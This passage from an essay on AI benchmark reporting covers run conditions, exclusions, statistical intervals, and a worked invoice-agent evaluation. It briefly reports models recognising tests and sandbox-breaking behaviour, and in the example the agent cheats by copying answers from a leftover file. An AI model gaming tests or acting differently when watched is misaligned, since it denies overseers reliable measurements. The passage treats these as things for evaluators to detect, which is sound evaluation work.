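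Companies also have to describe the test conditions. According to *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's standard setup averaged results over five trials, with maximum reasoning effort, default sampling and up to a million tokens of context. Such details are easy to get wrong. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the token limit for one test from a million to unlimited. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from maximum to high. The tests themselves can also change. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations since the release and added the model's results on the new versions, so a score without a version number could refer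 to either version.

Some companies put these details on another page, as Google DeepMind does with *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which is fine as long as the page stays available. Outside evaluators can set a standard for reporting them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists temperatures and output limits, and says that the company repeats a question up to 30 times if the connection to the model fails, then reviews any remaining failures by hand.

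Exclusions are harder to interpret. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI had left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 used a backup model. Fable's safeguards probably triggered the switch. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when those safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic answers it with an older model. Leaving those tasks out makes sense for measuring Fable 5.2 itself, but a customer who sends such a request still gets the older model's answer. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that solved 50 of the other 91 would score 55% without the nine, and anything from 50% to 59% with them. The safest course is to publish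 both scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one small drop, in results on election integrity, as within the margin of error, which accounts only for chance. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Assuming one run per vulnerability, the 95% intervals would extend less than two points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often included suspicions of being tested than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, a problem that testing on more vulnerabilities would not solve.

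### What the guidance asks for

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in an Evaluation Card with four entries:

1. What a higher score means, for example a better average on these items or mastery of named skills.
2. Whether the tasks have a structure, such as different items needing different skills.
3. Which conditions the evaluator varied and which stayed fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability.

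Jo and Wilson's own experiment shows how to fill in the third entry. They varied the wording of questions but kept the sampling settings the same and tested no long conversations. The card works well for exposing the theory behind a score, but none of its entries is specifically about refusals or cheating, so an evaluator could complete it without mentioning either.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls a model's success rate on the benchmark's own items its benchmark accuracy, and its success rate on the wider population of similar questions its generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, so NIST wants evaluators to say which one they are estimating.

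NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which work much like item response theory but treat the questions as draws from a larger population. In tests with 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals than averaging did, but it requires more assumptions. A set of models scored about 83% on both a table-reading task and a task about judging logical arguments. The method showed that their results on the table task were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more from question to question.

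A separate NIST draft covers the whole process of running a benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft, and its guide has the most detailed list of what to record. The Network says evaluators should document which company served the model, whether safeguards were on, any attempts to get around them, and every change to the prompt. They should also check the transcripts for cheating and report any signs that the model recognised a test. The Network considers it best practice to preregister, which means fixing the experiments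 and a draft of the report before getting access to the model. But the guide explicitly doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still overstate what the results show.

The European Union has a stronger means of influence. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A pass rate alone can't demonstrate any of the three, which roughly require a result to be sound under test conditions, carry over to real conditions, and come out the same when someone repeats the evaluation.

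### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, and every run so far has succeeded. If the true rate were exactly 99%, n independent runs would all succeed with probability 0.99^n. For 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the claim takes 299 runs without a failure. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the table.

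| Success rate claimed | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a model with a true success rate of 99.5% would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the column before starting, which is one reason to preregister. An evaluator who sees one failure and then continues to 473 runs to use the last column gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true rate of exactly 99% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

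The scope of the claim depends on how the evaluator divides the runs among tasks. If all 299 runs are attempts at one task, the claim applies only to that task. If they are single attempts at 299 tasks drawn at random, it applies to the model's average success rate over the collection the tasks came from. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks make 300 runs, but they support a claim about the whole collection much less well. A model that always fails 2% of the tasks in the collection and always solves the rest would have a perfect record on 100 random tasks about 13% of the time, however often it repeated them, but on 300 random tasks only about 0.2% of the time.

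To claim 99% success on each of 100 tasks, an evaluator would need 299 runs of each task without a failure, or 29,900 runs in total. Eight runs of a task without a failure show only that its success rate is probably above 69%.

### A model report

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounting system. It received 4,000 invoices in 2025. An evaluator draws 100 of them at random and has the agent process each one eight times in a copy of the system. The report might look like this:

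| Entry | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Ability claimed | A standing but fallible ability to process invoices like those this company received in 2025, with the software described below |
| Items | 100 invoices, a random sample of the 4,000 |
| Success | The supplier, amount, tax code and due date are all correct, and no other record has changed |
| Conditions | Named versions of the model and its harness; one set of instructions, which the evaluator chose using 30 other invoices; default temperature; at most 50 steps; normal safeguards on |
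| Runs | Eight per invoice, each in a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier runs |
| Pass rate | 80% (640 of 800 runs); 95% interval 78% to 82% for these 100 invoices, 74% to 86% for all 4,000 |
| pass@8 | 92%; interval 85% to 96% for all 4,000 |
| pass^8 | 54%; interval 44% to 63% for all 4,000 |
| Refusals and cheating | The agent refused in 16 runs, and in 6 it copied the answer from a file that the evaluator had left in the system. All 22 count as failures. Without them, the pass rate would be 82% |
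| Technical failures | The server crashed during 9 further runs, which the evaluator repeated |
| Signs of recognising a test | In 11 runs, the agent wrote that the invoice might be part of a test |

The evaluator should also publish the spread of results across invoices:

| Successful runs out of eight | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices | 54 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

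Readers can check most of the report from this second table. The pass@8 is 92% because the agent failed all eight runs on eight of the 100 invoices, which account for 64 of the 160 failed runs. The two intervals for the pass rate correspond to NIST's two kinds of accuracy. The observed success rates have a variance of about 0.100 across invoices, so the standard error for all 4,000 invoices is √(0.100/100), or 3.2 points. For the 100 invoices alone, the variance within invoices is about 0.069, so the standard error is √(0.069/800), or 0.9 points.

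The evaluator chose the instructions using 30 invoices that were separate from the 100 used for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of a benchmark's items to tune the prompt and 20 to 30% for the final score, though it adds that absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages. If the evaluator had split the 100 invoices this way and kept 25 for the final score, the interval for the whole 4,000 would have extended about 12 points either way instead of 6. The evaluator didn't have to split them because invoices were plentiful.

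### What the invoice results support

The company's managers will probably want a sentence, not a table. Some of the sentences they might write go well beyond the evidence.

| Sentence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "If we pick one of last year's invoices at random, the agent has about an 80% chance of processing it correctly." | Yes, within about six points. |
| "In eight attempts, the agent gets about nine invoices in ten right at least once." | Yes, though this is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was right. |
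| "The agent has an 80% chance on any invoice." | No. It succeeded every time on 54 invoices and never on 8. |
| "The agent gets most invoices right eight times out of eight." | Not quite. The estimate is 54%, but the interval goes down to 44%. |
| "The agent will always get those 54 invoices right." | No. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a success rate of 70%. |
| "The agent can't process the 8 invoices it always failed." | No. On any one of them, its success rate could be as high as 31%. |
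| "The agent would do as well for our sister company." | No. The sample contains none of that company's invoices. |
| "The agent can do bookkeeping." | No. Entering invoices is only one part of bookkeeping. |

The managers might still want to know how far to trust the agent on an invoice it has always got right. The evaluator can estimate this by using seven of the runs to predict the eighth. Averaged over which run is left out, the agent succeeded in all seven other runs on 56 invoices, and in the left-out run on 54 of those. So after seven successes, the chance of another is about 96%. That may be good enough if a clerk checks the payments each week, but not if nobody does.

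A claim that a new agent is better than an old one should come with a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Suppose the company's old agent scored 74% on the same 100 invoices, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.4²), or 4.7 points, and the interval runs from 3 points worse to 15 points better. But the same invoices were probably hard for both agents, so the evaluator can instead subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each invoice. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is only 2 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 10 points better. Publishing the results for each item lets other people make this comparison later.

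### Benchmarks as engineering tools

Some researchers would find all this excessive. In their view, which Jo and Wilson discuss, benchmarks exist to help developers improve models quickly. A plain average is easy to compute and explain, and it doesn't matter exactly what it measures as long as it tends to rise when models get more useful. Jo and Wilson reply that this use is legitimate but still involves assumptions about which score differences are meaningful and which are noise.

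Those assumptions can affect which version of the invoice agent its developers keep. Suppose they test each new version once on the same 100 invoices and keep the one with the higher score. The scores of two identical versions would differ by four points or more about a third of the time, so the developers would often mistake random variation for improvement. To avoid this, they need to have measured the variation between runs at least once, but they don't need a theory of capability.

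A company can reasonably skip the evaluation report for scores it uses only internally. A developer who compares ten versions of a model in an afternoon isn't claiming that any of them has an ability. But once the company puts a score in an announcement, customers will read it as a claim about what the model can do for them.

Other researchers mainly want benchmarks to predict how a model will do in real use. Jo and Wilson agree with this aim, and say that an explicit account of what a score measures helps show what it predicts. Predictions fail if the model has seen the items before, and repeated runs can't reveal this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program that addresses this problem by testing models on data their developers can't access.

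### When runs are expensive

A stronger objection is that repeated runs cost too much. ARC Prize's higher-scoring run of GPT-6 Astra cost $19,000, so eight such runs would cost about $150,000. The International Network recommends balancing the number of runs against the budget, but does not say what evaluators should give up when money is short.

Repeated runs are often a poor use of money if the evaluator wants only an average. With the same number of runs, the company could have tested 800 invoices once each and known the agent's pass rate to within about 3 points instead of 6, but it would have learned nothing about consistency. Two runs on each of 400 invoices would have been a good compromise, giving a margin of about 3.5 points and a direct measure of how often two runs agree.

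Evaluators with few tasks can reduce the number of runs by repeating only some of the tasks. Running each of the 100 invoices once, and a random 25 of them seven more times, would take 275 runs instead of the 800 needed to run every invoice eight times. If the agent got 14 of the 25 right every time, the interval for pass^8 would be wide, from 37% to 73%, but still narrow enough to rule out a perfectly consistent agent. The 25 have to be chosen at random. If the evaluator instead retried only the failed invoices, once each, and counted any success, the agent's score would rise from 80% to about 87% without any improvement in the agent.

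For agent tasks that take hours or days, even this may be out of reach. Suppose an evaluator has 12 long software tasks and money for 24 runs. A minimal report would then contain:

- the exact model, harness and tools, the limit on time or money per run, and whether safeguards were on
- how the evaluator chose the tasks
- the result of every run, task by task, with at least two runs per task
- the number of refusals, cheating runs and technical failures, and how each affected the score
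- any help that a person gave the agent during a run

Someone should also read all 24 transcripts to find out why runs failed. This is feasible at this scale and often more informative than another run.

With so few tasks, percentages can be misleading. If the agent completes five of the 12 tasks on both runs, three on one run and four on neither, it succeeds in 13 of 24 runs, or 54%. The confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 26% to 83%, and even that assumes the 12 tasks were a random sample, when evaluators usually pick long tasks by hand. It is better to give the counts, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for its simulated network attack. In this example, the evaluator can report that the agent completed eight of the 12 tasks at least once, and five of them both times, within the stated budget.
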